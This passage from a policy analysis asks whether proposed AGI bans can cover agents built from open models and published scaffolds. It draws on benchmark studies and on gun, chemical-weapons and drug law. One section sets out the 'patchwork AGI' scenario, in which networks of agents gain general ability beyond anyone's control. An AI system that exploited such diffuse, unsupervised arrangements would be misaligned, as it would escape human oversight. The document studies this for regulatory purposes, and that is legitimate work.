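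*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the losses. An agent that reads another agent's summary can't have more information about the answer than one that has read and fully used the original material, because a summary can lose information but can't add any. In experiments on questions that require several facts, a single agent matched or beat five kinds of team when both were allowed the same number of reasoning tokens, except when that number was very small. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the best type of team 38%. The theory predicts that teams should catch up when the material is too long or cluttered for one agent to use well, or when the team uses more reasoning tokens.

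Equal budgets are the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but a law has to deal with what people can build, and the bills don't require the hobbyist to run twenty copies on the budget of one. Even a larger budget can support only so many agents. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, and their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, against about 7 for a single agent.

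### Joining different models

A person could also combine models from different developers, hoping that each would catch the others' mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested this with 67 models from 21 providers. The best model solved 83.6% of 330 competition mathematics problems, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model. All 67 failed on the remaining 5.2%, about two and a half times the share that Chen's statistical model predicted from the overlap between pairs of models. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore score above 94.8% on these problems.

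Even the gain below the limit is hard to achieve, because the scaffold must pick out the correct answer from those the models give. Chen tried four automatic selectors on a set of 15 models, and the best captured about 9% of the possible improvement, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Simple voting among three models of unequal quality scored an average of 10 points below the best of the three on harder questions, because the weaker ones outvoted it. Different models of similar quality scored an average of 2.7 points higher than repeated samples from the best one.

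Other studies also suggest little gain from combining models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting contest about new companies in which one pair of models did slightly better than the best individual model, but the difference was not statistically significant. No larger group beat the best individual model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that choosing the best model for each of fourteen benchmarks would add only 2.4 points to the strongest model's relative score. Ten mediocre models that all answer the same question are therefore a poor substitute for one good model.

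Chen's limit applies only when the scaffold selects one of the answers it receives. A scaffold that splits the problem, runs code or writes a new answer from several partial ones can exceed it. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), for example, a model read parallel attempts at web research and wrote a final answer from them. On one benchmark, the final answer was correct for more questions than the number that at least one of eight attempts got right. But the model that wrote the final answers was stronger than the one that made the attempts, so some of the improvement came from using a better model.

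### Weaker models against a stronger one

The most direct test for a compute cap is whether a scaffold can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its parameters. The test questions were about what characters in a story believe or want, given what each has seen. Each model writing a scaffold could practise on 5% of the questions, and the researchers then ran its scaffold on 3,900 others.

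| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold it built itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average over all the scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold that people designed | 93.9% |

The smaller model overtook the larger one even with a scaffold it built itself. On these tests, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 27 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold, but with the scaffold that people designed, it scored 94.1%, almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini.

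But the tests were narrow, and the scaffolds were closely tailored to them. Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning from the model into ordinary code, such as a program that tracks who saw an object move. On one of the four tests, the best builders found rules that answered every question. The comparison also gave GPT-5.4 no scaffold, though anyone using it seriously would add one. These results should carry limited weight in a law concerned with generality, because code written for one kind of question doesn't help with other kinds.

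Scaffolds written by a stronger model complicate compute accounting. GPT-5.5 is stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, and it wrote the scaffold as a few files of code. Aguirre's cap counts all the computation that could have affected an output, which should include GPT-5.5's training. But nobody could tell from the files how much computation that training used, and someone who downloaded them might not know that a large model wrote them.

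The size of the coordinating model is also a poor guide to what the whole system can do. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a coordinator with 8 billion parameters that calls on tools and other models. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, while Qwen3-235B, about thirty times larger, scored 14.0% with basic tools. Much of the system's ability was in the models it called, so an inspector who examined only the coordinator would miss it.

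The evidence for long-running work is thinner but points in the same direction. In *FromPitch2Board* (2026), where agents manage a simulated football club, replacing a bare scaffold with a fuller one improved management scores by 0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations. Replacing the Flash version of the model with the supposedly stronger Pro version changed them by −0.08 to +0.09. Managing a club resembles running a shop more than a reasoning test does, but two versions of one model are a small sample.

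### Does the ability come mainly from the model?

Several results suggest that changing an agent's scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, makes little difference to what the agent can do. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, replaced its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither made a statistically significant difference (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of resampled comparisons. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

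By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold could change one model's score by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a test of the research and file handling that an assistant might do. At the harder level, the most capable Anthropic model in the study gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

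These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR and the coding study compared scaffolds that already had a loop, tools and a way to see the results of each action, and refining those further added little. The very large gains come from giving a model something it lacked, such as a program to do its bookkeeping or a way to read several sources at once. Starace's result is a reason not to treat this as a rule, because even the simplest scaffold in that comparison had a loop. Still, a hobbyist can reasonably expect the first few hundred lines of scaffold to help a great deal. After that, a better model usually helps more than a cleverer arrangement of the old one.

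Nobody in these studies assembled clearly weaker models into an agent that matched a much stronger, equally well-equipped one across a broad range of work. Assemblies have matched stronger models on tasks that divide into separate parts or that a program can check. A cap far below today's frontier would therefore probably limit what people could assemble, particularly for planning and judgement. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would not, because it allows models that are already strong and need only a basic scaffold to act.

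### Patchwork AGI

The hobbyist controls all twenty copies, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen if nobody controlled the whole system. The Google DeepMind researchers argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it individually. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They start from the premise that AI skills are uneven, with one agent good at searching, another at reading documents and another at running code. If agents can find each other and pass work along, the network can do whatever any of its members can do, and also tasks that require several of them.

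They expect this mainly for economic reasons. Most tasks don't need the most powerful model, so businesses will prefer cheap specialised models and pay for software that sends each task to the right one. Scaffolds increase the specialisation, because a scaffold that suits one field often makes an agent worse at others. Common protocols for connecting agents make them easier to combine. Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" (2019) had already argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited services working together than from a single agent.

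Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a financial report. A coordinator asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. They describe the result as an ability that no individual agent holds. But the agents in this example differ mostly in their tools, and a single good model with all of those tools could attempt the whole report. In Kim and colleagues' study, single agents attempted such work and did less well than a team. In the Minecraft results, however, teams lost the most performance on tasks in which every step depends on the previous one. This counts against the hypothesis, because a general intelligence has to handle such tasks.

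The experiments used small teams for short periods, however, so they provide little evidence about a market of thousands of specialised agents. Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a possibility worth preparing for. They think it could develop gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator, and that people might not notice at first. They suggest watching for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

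They also allow for human members. They would still call the network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical errands. The British draft similarly treats a capability as independent when people merely provide labour at the system's direction. But the draft and the American bills all assume that somebody develops or operates the system. In a patchwork, a thousand businesses might each run one lawful agent, and the banned system would exist only in the interactions between those agents.

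### Why a fixed cap allows more each year

A compute cap limits how much arithmetic goes into a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same arithmetic, and the cap does not restrict this progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability and as a rise in the capability a given amount of compute can produce.

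Some of the improvement comes from better network designs. The transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel, replaced older networks that read one word at a time. Some comes from using the same compute differently, for example on a smaller model that learns from more text. Developers can also train a small model on the answers and worked reasoning of a larger one, a method called distillation. Aguirre's count should arguably include the larger model's training compute in the smaller one's total, but a simple cap on each training run would leave it out.

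*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that algorithmic advances made training 22,000 times more efficient in ten years. That is a factor of about 2.7 per year, close to the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition. After five years at that pace, a training run at Aguirre's cap would produce a model that would take about 1.5×10^29 FLOP to train with today's methods.

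Progress may not be so steady. The improvements tested in the study's own experiments made very small models only about 8 times more efficient, because the most important ones help mainly at larger scales. At 2023 levels of compute, the move to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale), and most of the rest came from rebalancing model size and data. Progress under a cap might therefore be slow for years and then jump when somebody finds a better design. A regulator could not count on gains staying small under a cap, because the 8-fold figure applies to models trained with 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, and even GPT-2 took about 10^21.

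More accurate models also make better parts. By the voting formula, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% cuts the votes needed per step in a million-step task from ten to four, and makes much longer tasks feasible without voting. Each time a developer released a better open-weight model under the cap, anyone could put it into the hobbyist's published scaffold of a few thousand lines and get a more capable agent without editing the code.

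## How has firearms law dealt with guns built from parts?

A problem like the hobbyist's agent has already come up in American gun law. Companies began selling all the parts of a pistol in one box, with one important part slightly unfinished. They argued that the box did not contain a gun, so they did not need to get a licence, check the buyer's background or stamp a serial number on the parts. Buyers who finished the work at home had working pistols, known as ghost guns, that police could rarely trace.

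### Two definitions in one statute

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires people who make, import or deal in firearms to get a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Makers and importers must put a serial number on each firearm. These duties apply only to items that meet the Act's definition of a "firearm". The Supreme Court interpreted two parts of that definition in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the leading case on gun kits.

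One part of the definition is functional and covers any weapon "which will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosion. It specifies no shape or material, so it covers even a gun disguised as an umbrella. It expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events.

The other part of the definition covers the frame or receiver, which houses the hammer, bolt and firing mechanism. This component counts as a firearm even when a dealer sells it alone, while a barrel or trigger does not. A person can therefore buy most of a gun without a background check but has to pass one to buy the frame or receiver from a dealer. A 1938 law had treated "any part or parts" of a covered weapon as a firearm, and Congress dropped that wording in 1968.

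Controlling one component made sense while few people could produce it. In 1968, the equipment, materials and designs cost too much for most individuals to make guns reliably. 3D printing and stronger plastics later made it practical to finish a frame at home. Law enforcement agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, issued a rule in 2022 to cover these products. A kit counts as a firearm if somebody can readily complete, assemble or convert it into a working gun. A partly complete frame or receiver counts if somebody can readily finish it, but a raw block of metal does not. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists the eight factors ATF weighs to decide what "readily" means: time,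 ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. The rule applies to businesses, and people may still make guns for their own use.

ATF's trace count for 2023, the first full year after the rule took effect, was higher still, at about 27,500. The increase doesn't show that the rule failed, because trace counts are a poor measure of its effect on sales. Police often recover a gun years after its sale, and several states passed laws of their own in the same period. The counts also depend on how well police recognise home-made guns and how often they report them.

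### The 21-minute pistol

Gun makers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect. Two lower courts agreed that the Act does not cover a kit or an unfinished frame, however close it is to completion. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that by seven votes to two.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion uses one product as its example, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contains every component of a Glock-style semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

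To fall under the functional definition, the kit had to be a "weapon" already. Gorsuch argued from ordinary language that it was. Words for man-made things, which linguists call artifact nouns, describe objects by their purpose, so people often use them for unfinished objects whose purpose is obvious. A writer can ask for opinions on a novel that is still a manuscript, and people call a flat-packed IKEA table a table before they assemble it. Likewise, a rifle in pieces for cleaning is still a weapon. The statute also treats a starter gun as a weapon, although it normally can't fire a bullet until someone alters it. And if Congress had meant to cover only working guns, it would have had no reason to add "designed to" or "readily be converted".

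The Court also used the starter gun to decide how much work "readily" allows. A starter gun does not fire bullets and its makers do not design it to, so the definition can only cover it because people can readily convert it to do so. An earlier court had found that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one in under an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. Polymer80's kit takes no more time, skill or equipment than that, so it meets the test too. This is the most useful step in the opinion for anyone drafting an AI law, because the Court could compare the kit with a starter gun instead of arguing about what "readily" means.

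Gorsuch reached the same result for Polymer80's unfinished frame, sold separately. It differs from a finished frame mainly in having some plastic tabs, which a novice can remove in minutes before drilling a few holes. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and even the plaintiffs said they did not object to that practice.

### What the Court left open

Under this reasoning, some kits will still be too incomplete, or too hard to assemble, to count as weapons, just as a few lines of text are not a novel and a pile of logs is not a table. Gorsuch compared this limit to the old puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone takes away one grain at a time, at some point the heap is gone, but nobody can say which grain made the difference.

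The Supreme Court did not say where that point lies. The plaintiffs had attacked the whole rule instead of its application to a particular product, so the rule survived once the majority found some products it could lawfully cover. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he was not certain this was the right test, but said he would have joined the majority if it was. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the test would uphold even a plainly wrong definition. In his example, a statute regulates motorcycles and an agency defines "motorcycle" to include any motorised vehicle. That definition would pass the majority's test because some motorised vehicles are motorcycles.

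Thomas has a point, and it makes the decision weaker support for functional definitions than the 7–2 vote suggests. The case establishes that a product 21 minutes from completion can count as the finished thing, but it doesn't settle whether one that needs 21 hours can.

Thomas's second objection was that the words "readily be converted" appear in the functional definition but not in the one for frames and receivers. A year before issuing the rule, ATF itself had argued in another case that the words therefore did not apply to unfinished receivers. Thomas warned that if an object counts as whatever it could be turned into, every AR-15, a very popular semi-automatic rifle, might be an illegal machine gun, since people can convert one with cheap bits of metal. Gorsuch replied that machine guns fall under a different statute with different wording.

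This objection is stronger against the AI bills. The Sanders–Casar summary covers any system that people can "easily" modify to reach human performance, and the introduced bill bans possession. Under such wording, owners of an ordinary model could be in the position that Thomas feared for AR-15 owners.

The majority also declined to decide whether ATF may consider the tools and instructions that come with a part. Thomas included a photograph of two similar unfinished receivers, one with drill bits and a jig (a guide that shows where to drill). ATF's rule covered only the one with the jig. The same question would arise if a developer published a model with a ready-made scaffold and a setup guide instead of the model file alone.

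### Naming the combination

Gorsuch thought the plaintiffs' best argument was that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to regulate collections of parts. The Act's definition of a "destructive device", such as a bomb or grenade, includes any "combination of parts" from which somebody can readily assemble one. Its definition of a silencer also includes combinations of parts, and even a single part intended only for making one. The definition of an ordinary gun has no such clause. Gorsuch answered that this definition, though narrower, can still cover some kits.

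That answer worked for a box containing a whole pistol, but it might not work for parts with several uses. In 1992 the Court considered a pistol that Thompson/Center Arms sold with a conversion kit. The owner could assemble the parts into either a lawful long rifle or a short-barrelled one, which the law regulated much more strictly. The company won, with a plurality finding the statute ambiguous and resolving the doubt in the company's favour, and Justice Antonin Scalia relying on the absence of a combination clause.

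The hobbyist's parts are much more like Thompson/Center's than Polymer80's, because the same model, database and browser could make either a research assistant that waits for instructions or an agent that runs a business for six weeks. The British draft leaves the question of whether separate files can be a single system to the ordinary meaning of "system". A combination clause would remove the argument that they cannot. The clause would still need a limit based on purpose, like the one for single silencer parts, or it would cover most computers with an internet connection.

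### The rule in late 2026

After the Supreme Court's decision, the Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, sent the case back to the trial judge, Reed O'Connor. Defense Distributed, which sells gun-making products, and the Second Amendment Foundation then argued that the rule was unconstitutional, a question the Supreme Court had not considered.

On 17 August 2026 O'Connor agreed, holding that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms and is too vague to enforce. The list of eight factors is open-ended, with no thresholds and no guidance on how to weigh the factors against each other, so the test relied on "guesswork and intuition", words quoted in Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. His order protects only Defense Distributed, the foundation and its present and future members, and covers only four of the company's products, so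 the rule still applies to everyone else.

Gun-control supporters have also challenged the rule, but a federal appeals court threw out the case brought by California and the advocacy group Giffords, according to *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (Stempel, 2026). A greater threat to the rule may come from *United States v. Deare* (2026), in which the Fifth Circuit held in November that the Second Amendment covers gun sales. The judges did not strike down dealer licensing, but told the trial court to reconsider a prosecution for dealing without a licence. The ATF rule works by extending licensing duties to kits, so it would lose much of its force if those duties were struck down.

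The vagueness half of O'Connor's ruling has a direct counterpart in these definitions of AI, because Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" and the American bills' "can easily be modified" come with neither a list of factors nor an example like the starter gun. The half about the right to keep arms has no direct counterpart, since no constitutional amendment protects a right to keep AI agents.

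### Britain's household-tools test

Britain's Firearms Act 1982 is more definite. It treats an imitation firearm that looks like a real one as a real gun if it is "readily convertible" into one. An imitation is readily convertible if a person can convert it without any special skill in making or adapting guns, and the work needs no equipment beyond what people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes. The Act sets no limit on time or cost. Accused people have a defence if they show that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, that the imitation was convertible.

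British law generally requires a certificate to own a gun, so the test affects even people who just keep a convertible imitation at home. In early 2025 the National Crime Agency and the police concluded from tests that blank-firing pistols from four Turkish manufacturers were readily convertible. Adults had been able to buy them without a licence. Police held an amnesty that February so owners could hand in what had turned out to be illegal firearms.

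Those pistols had been convertible all along, and the authorities only learned this later. An AI model, however, could sit unchanged on someone's computer for a year and then become readily convertible because a stranger published a better scaffold.

### How readily does a model become an agent?

The table compares the Polymer80 kit with the task facing someone who finds the hobbyist's scaffold on the public code site and wants a similar agent. It uses the five ATF factors that are easiest to apply. The agent entries are rough estimates, and the number of chips comes from Aguirre's figures for running twenty copies.

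| Factor | Polymer80's pistol kit | The hobbyist's scaffold and an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 minutes in ATF's test | Perhaps an afternoon, much of it spent downloading |
| Ease | Trim some plastic, drill a few holes, fit the parts | Install the software and connect the accounts it will use |
| Expertise | None beyond following online videos | Some familiarity with running software, or a chatbot to explain it |
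| Equipment | Common tools | A home computer and about 6 to 200 rented chips |
| Availability of parts | Everything comes in the box | The model and scaffold are free online; chips rent by the hour |

On most of these factors, a model and a published scaffold are about as close to an agent as a starter gun is to a pistol. The equipment factor is less clear. Few people have a rack of AI chips at home, so the British test, read literally, would not cover the agent, but anyone with a home computer can rent the chips. A drafter who borrowed that test would have to specify whether rented equipment counts.

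The scaffold alone is less like the kit, because it contains no model. ATF concedes that the functional definition does not cover stand-alone barrels or triggers. But if the hobbyist added a short script that fetched the model automatically, the download would provide everything except the chips, and the comparison with "Buy Build Shoot" would be strong.

Someone who starts with only a model has a little more to do. The first few hundred lines of scaffold bring most of the benefit, and unlike a pistol kit, which someone has to drill, the model can do this work itself, as GPT-5.4-mini did in the experiment by Qian and colleagues. As models get better at writing scaffolds, turning any of them into an agent will take less time and expertise, so a law that relied on those two factors would eventually treat every strong general model as a finished agent. Congress set a more stable standard when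 it specifically named starter guns. A statute could similarly name a particular simple scaffold and classify models by what they can do in it, even if people later write better software.

An assembled agent is also harder to test than a converted starter gun, which takes one shot to check. The stranger could have an agent running by evening and still not know for weeks whether it does expert work across a broad range of tasks, which would make it illegal under a scheme like Aguirre's. Gun manufacturers unsure of a product's legal status can send it to ATF for a ruling before they sell it, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in *VanDerStok*. AI companies could use a similar service, but it would suit a hobbyist less well, since any ruling might be out of date after the next change to the code.

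### Does an agent have a receiver?

If agents had one indispensable part, lawmakers could regulate that part and worry less about what people build around it. A gun's receiver suits this kind of regulation because almost every gun needs one and it has little use outside a gun. It is also a solid object that a manufacturer can engrave with a serial number.

A model's weights are the closest equivalent to a gun's regulated part. Every such agent needs a model, and few companies can afford to train a strong one, so the compute thresholds in most of the AI bills already treat the model as the key part. But the weights that run the hobbyist's shop also translate letters and explain homework, so background checks on everyone who downloads them would burden all of those uses to control one. Serial numbers would not help either. Every copy of the file is identical, so a number would identify the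 model but not its owner.

An agent's abilities may also be spread over several models. Some guns pose a similar problem. ATF's old regulations defined the receiver as the part that houses all the key components, but many modern rifles, including the AR-15, divide those components between two pieces. The 2022 rule therefore covers parts that house only some of them. In *ToolOrchestra*, a small coordinator called on other models for much of its ability, so it would be hard to say which model corresponds to the receiver.

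The scaffold has the most obvious purpose of any part, since its loop and planner exist to make a model act. But anyone can rewrite a few hundred lines of ordinary code, and a rule against publishing that code might violate the right to free speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), a federal appeals court accepted in February 2026, in a case about files for printing guns, that code could be protected speech. The court still ruled against Defense Distributed for offering too few facts about its own files.

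The remaining option is to regulate compute. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, so they could carry serial numbers, but they are more like the workshop where a gun is made than the gun. Some American states now want to regulate the workshop too, by requiring 3D printers to block the printing of guns, as Schwaar (2026) explains in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*. Software in a printer can look for the shape of a gun part. A similar check would be harder on a chip, which does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model's answer goes to a person or back into the hobbyist's agent loop.

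## What do chemical controls show about banning by effect instead of by list?

It can be as hard to tell what a chemical plant is for as what a chip is for. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, and an inspector who finds a tank of it can't tell from the liquid which one the owner plans to make. Governments have tried banning chemicals by name, by family, by effect and by purpose for long enough to see how suppliers respond.

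### The ban and the inspection list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their intended purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All toxic chemicals and their precursors (chemicals that take part in making them) count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

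A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that stores chlorine to release over enemy trenches has a chemical weapon, whether or not chlorine is on a list. The criterion also covers poisons that the drafters had never heard of. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury in March 2018 was a chemical weapon under the convention, even though member states did not add Novichok agents to its lists until November 2019.

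The criterion is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot see intentions. Makers of pesticides, plastics and medicines all handle toxic chemicals, so inspectors enforcing only the broad ban would have to visit much of the world's chemical industry and work out the purpose of every tank. The convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority that applies the treaty, the drafters chose the scheduled chemicals based on their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial use.

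The schedules give inspectors specific chemicals to look for. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations, states declare their relevant sites, inspectors visit to check the declarations, and any member can request a "challenge" inspection of a site it suspects. Outside laboratories analyse the samples and must keep passing proficiency tests to keep that role. Some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals can also be inspected.

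Article II states that the schedules exist for verification. They determine where inspectors go, and a chemical left off them is still a weapon if it meets the criterion. The definition of a weapons production facility uses both the schedules and the criterion. It covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use, and plants that make any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. Capacity means the most a plant could produce, as shown by test runs under conditions "optimized for maximum quantity", regardless of what it is making when inspectors arrive. A regulator of AI agents would need a similar rule, because an agent's performance also depends on how the tester sets it up.

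### Weapons in two halves

The convention has already dealt with a weapon assembled from permitted parts. A binary shell keeps two chemicals apart until someone fires it, and they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. In an American design, one of the two chemicals was an ordinary alcohol.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals, munitions and equipment "together or separately", and its definition of a precursor expressly includes the key component of a binary system. If two canisters are stored in different warehouses, each is a chemical weapon if its owner intends it for one, so a court would not have to decide whether the two amount to a single weapon. This goes further than the combination clauses in American gun law, and the British AI draft has no equivalent.

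Under a similar rule for AI, the hobbyist's model, database and loop would each be lawful until the hobbyist held them to make a forbidden agent. But the convention's ban depends on purpose, while the AI bills mostly forbid a capability whatever its purpose. Running a small online shop is a peaceful purpose, so a direct copy of Article II would permit the agent. To prohibit it, a drafter would have to make unsupervised operation the forbidden purpose, for example by covering parts held to run a highly general agent without human direction.

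A prosecutor might find that purpose easier to prove than a chemist's. They could check the scaffold's settings to see whether a person had to approve the agent's actions, and its logs to see whether anybody did. But judges might not apply such a broad definition to everything it covers, since in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court declined to apply the American version of the criterion to a domestic quarrel.

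### From single drugs to families

Drug laws traditionally named each substance. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 does this and also covers some chemical families. In *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017), the Court of Appeal called the process of adding new drugs "cumbersome" and said it encourages makers to alter drugs slightly to stay ahead of the list.

The United States tried to solve this in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act. The Act treats a substance intended for human consumption as a top-schedule drug if it passes two tests. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and it must have a substantially similar or stronger effect, or its seller must claim or intend that it does. The Act doesn't define "substantially similar", so chemists can disagree in court about whether a molecule qualifies. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme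 Court addressed what a defendant must know to be convicted under the Act.

Congress chose a more exact method for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, defining them by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. A laboratory can check a substance's structure against those five changes without testing its effect on anyone. But the class may include harmless or medically useful molecules, and it excludes any opioid with a different core structure.

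China banned fentanyl derivatives as a class in May 2019 and many families of synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021. In *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026) counted drugs that toxicologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The cannabinoids that China controlled in 2021 appeared 100 times that year and 10 times in 2022. Britain had usually legislated earlier, but the falls in detections followed the Chinese controls more closely, probably because Chinese factories made much of the supply. The laws came too close together for a statistical test, so the comparison is only descriptive.

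New substances soon appeared outside the definitions. Toxicologists found two more synthetic cannabinoids in 2022. One lacked the "tail" that both the British and Chinese family definitions require, and the other had a linking group that the Chinese definition omitted. Detections of nitazenes, opioids structurally unrelated to fentanyl, rose from zero in 2020 to 26 in 2021, though the numbers are small compared with those for heroin. A class-wide fentanyl ban does not cover nitazenes, however closely their effects resemble fentanyl's.

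A family definition works in chemistry because molecules with similar structures often have similar effects. Structure is a poorer guide to what an AI model can do. Almost all leading language models are transformers, but so are many weak ones, so a ban on that structure would cover far too much. The nearest AI equivalent of a chemical family is a line of descent, meaning a named model and every altered version of it. California's SB 1047 took this approach by covering "derivatives". A line of descent would include a retrained copy of the hobbyist's model, but not another company's model with the same abilities.

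### "Capable of producing a psychoactive effect"

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect, without reference to chemical structure. It applies to any substance that "is capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has this effect if it changes the person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would include coffee and wine, so a schedule exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 already controls.

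The main offences concern production and supply and carry a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession alone is a crime only in prison. For possession with intent to supply, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended somebody to take the substance for its psychoactive effects. Sonny Chapman, a defendant in the 2017 case, had 408 canisters of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) and several bags of balloons in a car, and 13,800 more canisters in storage. Chapman said most of them were for whipping cream in a catering business, but the jury convicted him. The quantities and the balloons were evidence of purpose, much as "types and quantities" are under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

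The government's scientific advisers had expected trouble with the definition. In July 2015, Les Iversen, chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), warned ministers in a letter reported by The Independent that psychoactivity "cannot be unequivocally proven". That October, the ACMD (2015) proposed two additions to the bill. One tied the definition to laboratory tests showing that a substance acts on the same target in the body as a drug on the 1971 list. The other named example classes, such as stimulants and hallucinogens. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, accepted neither and left the testing to a separate forensic strategy.

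Under that strategy, a laboratory adds the substance to cells and checks whether it activates any of six targets, which correspond to the main groups of recreational drugs. Mind Hacks' *The science of the Psychoactive Drugs Act* (2016), a neuroscience blog post, pointed out that the test would miss salvia, a powerful hallucinogen, because it works through a receptor that isn't among the six. The test would also wrongly flag epinastine, a drug in eye drops that acts on one of the six but never reaches the brain. The post concluded that the government had added "a fixed list of banned drug effects" to its fixed list of drugs, which gave underground chemists a new list to design around. An AI regulator who tested for autonomy with six standard tasks would give developers the same opportunity.

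A broad definition still helps, because it lets officials add a seventh test without returning to Parliament. But in practice, the ban depends on a list of tested compounds. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), a prosecution requires a forensic laboratory to match the seized sample to a pure sample of a known compound, called a reference standard. If government scientists have tested that compound, they supply a statement and an expert witness. If the compound is new, the police must decide whether the case is worth pursuing once someone has commissioned the tests.

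Under the Act, whether a substance is capable of a psychoactive effect doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested it. Rock and colleagues are therefore not quite right to treat substances that nobody has formally tested for psychoactivity as outside the ban. In practice, though, a seller of an untested substance has little to fear until somebody tests it.

### Proving an effect in court

The courts required less proof than some scientists did. David Nutt, a leading drug researcher, argued in a paper for the Chapman appeal that only a brain-imaging study in human volunteers could prove that nitrous oxide acts directly on the brain. The Court of Appeal said such a study is "not a legal necessity". The defence had accepted another professor's evidence at trial that the gas is psychoactive.

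In *R v Rochester* (2018), the defendant relied on the ACMD's view that a substance is psychoactive only if it acts directly on the central nervous system. A minister had accepted that view, and the law firm Kangs Solicitors had expected courts to favour this narrower definition. The Court of Appeal refused to use the ACMD's opinion to interpret the Act and held that "Indirect effect is sufficient", as quoted in *An Update on Deaths in the United Kingdom from 'Poppers' (Alkyl Nitrites)* (Corkery, Copeland and colleagues, 2025).

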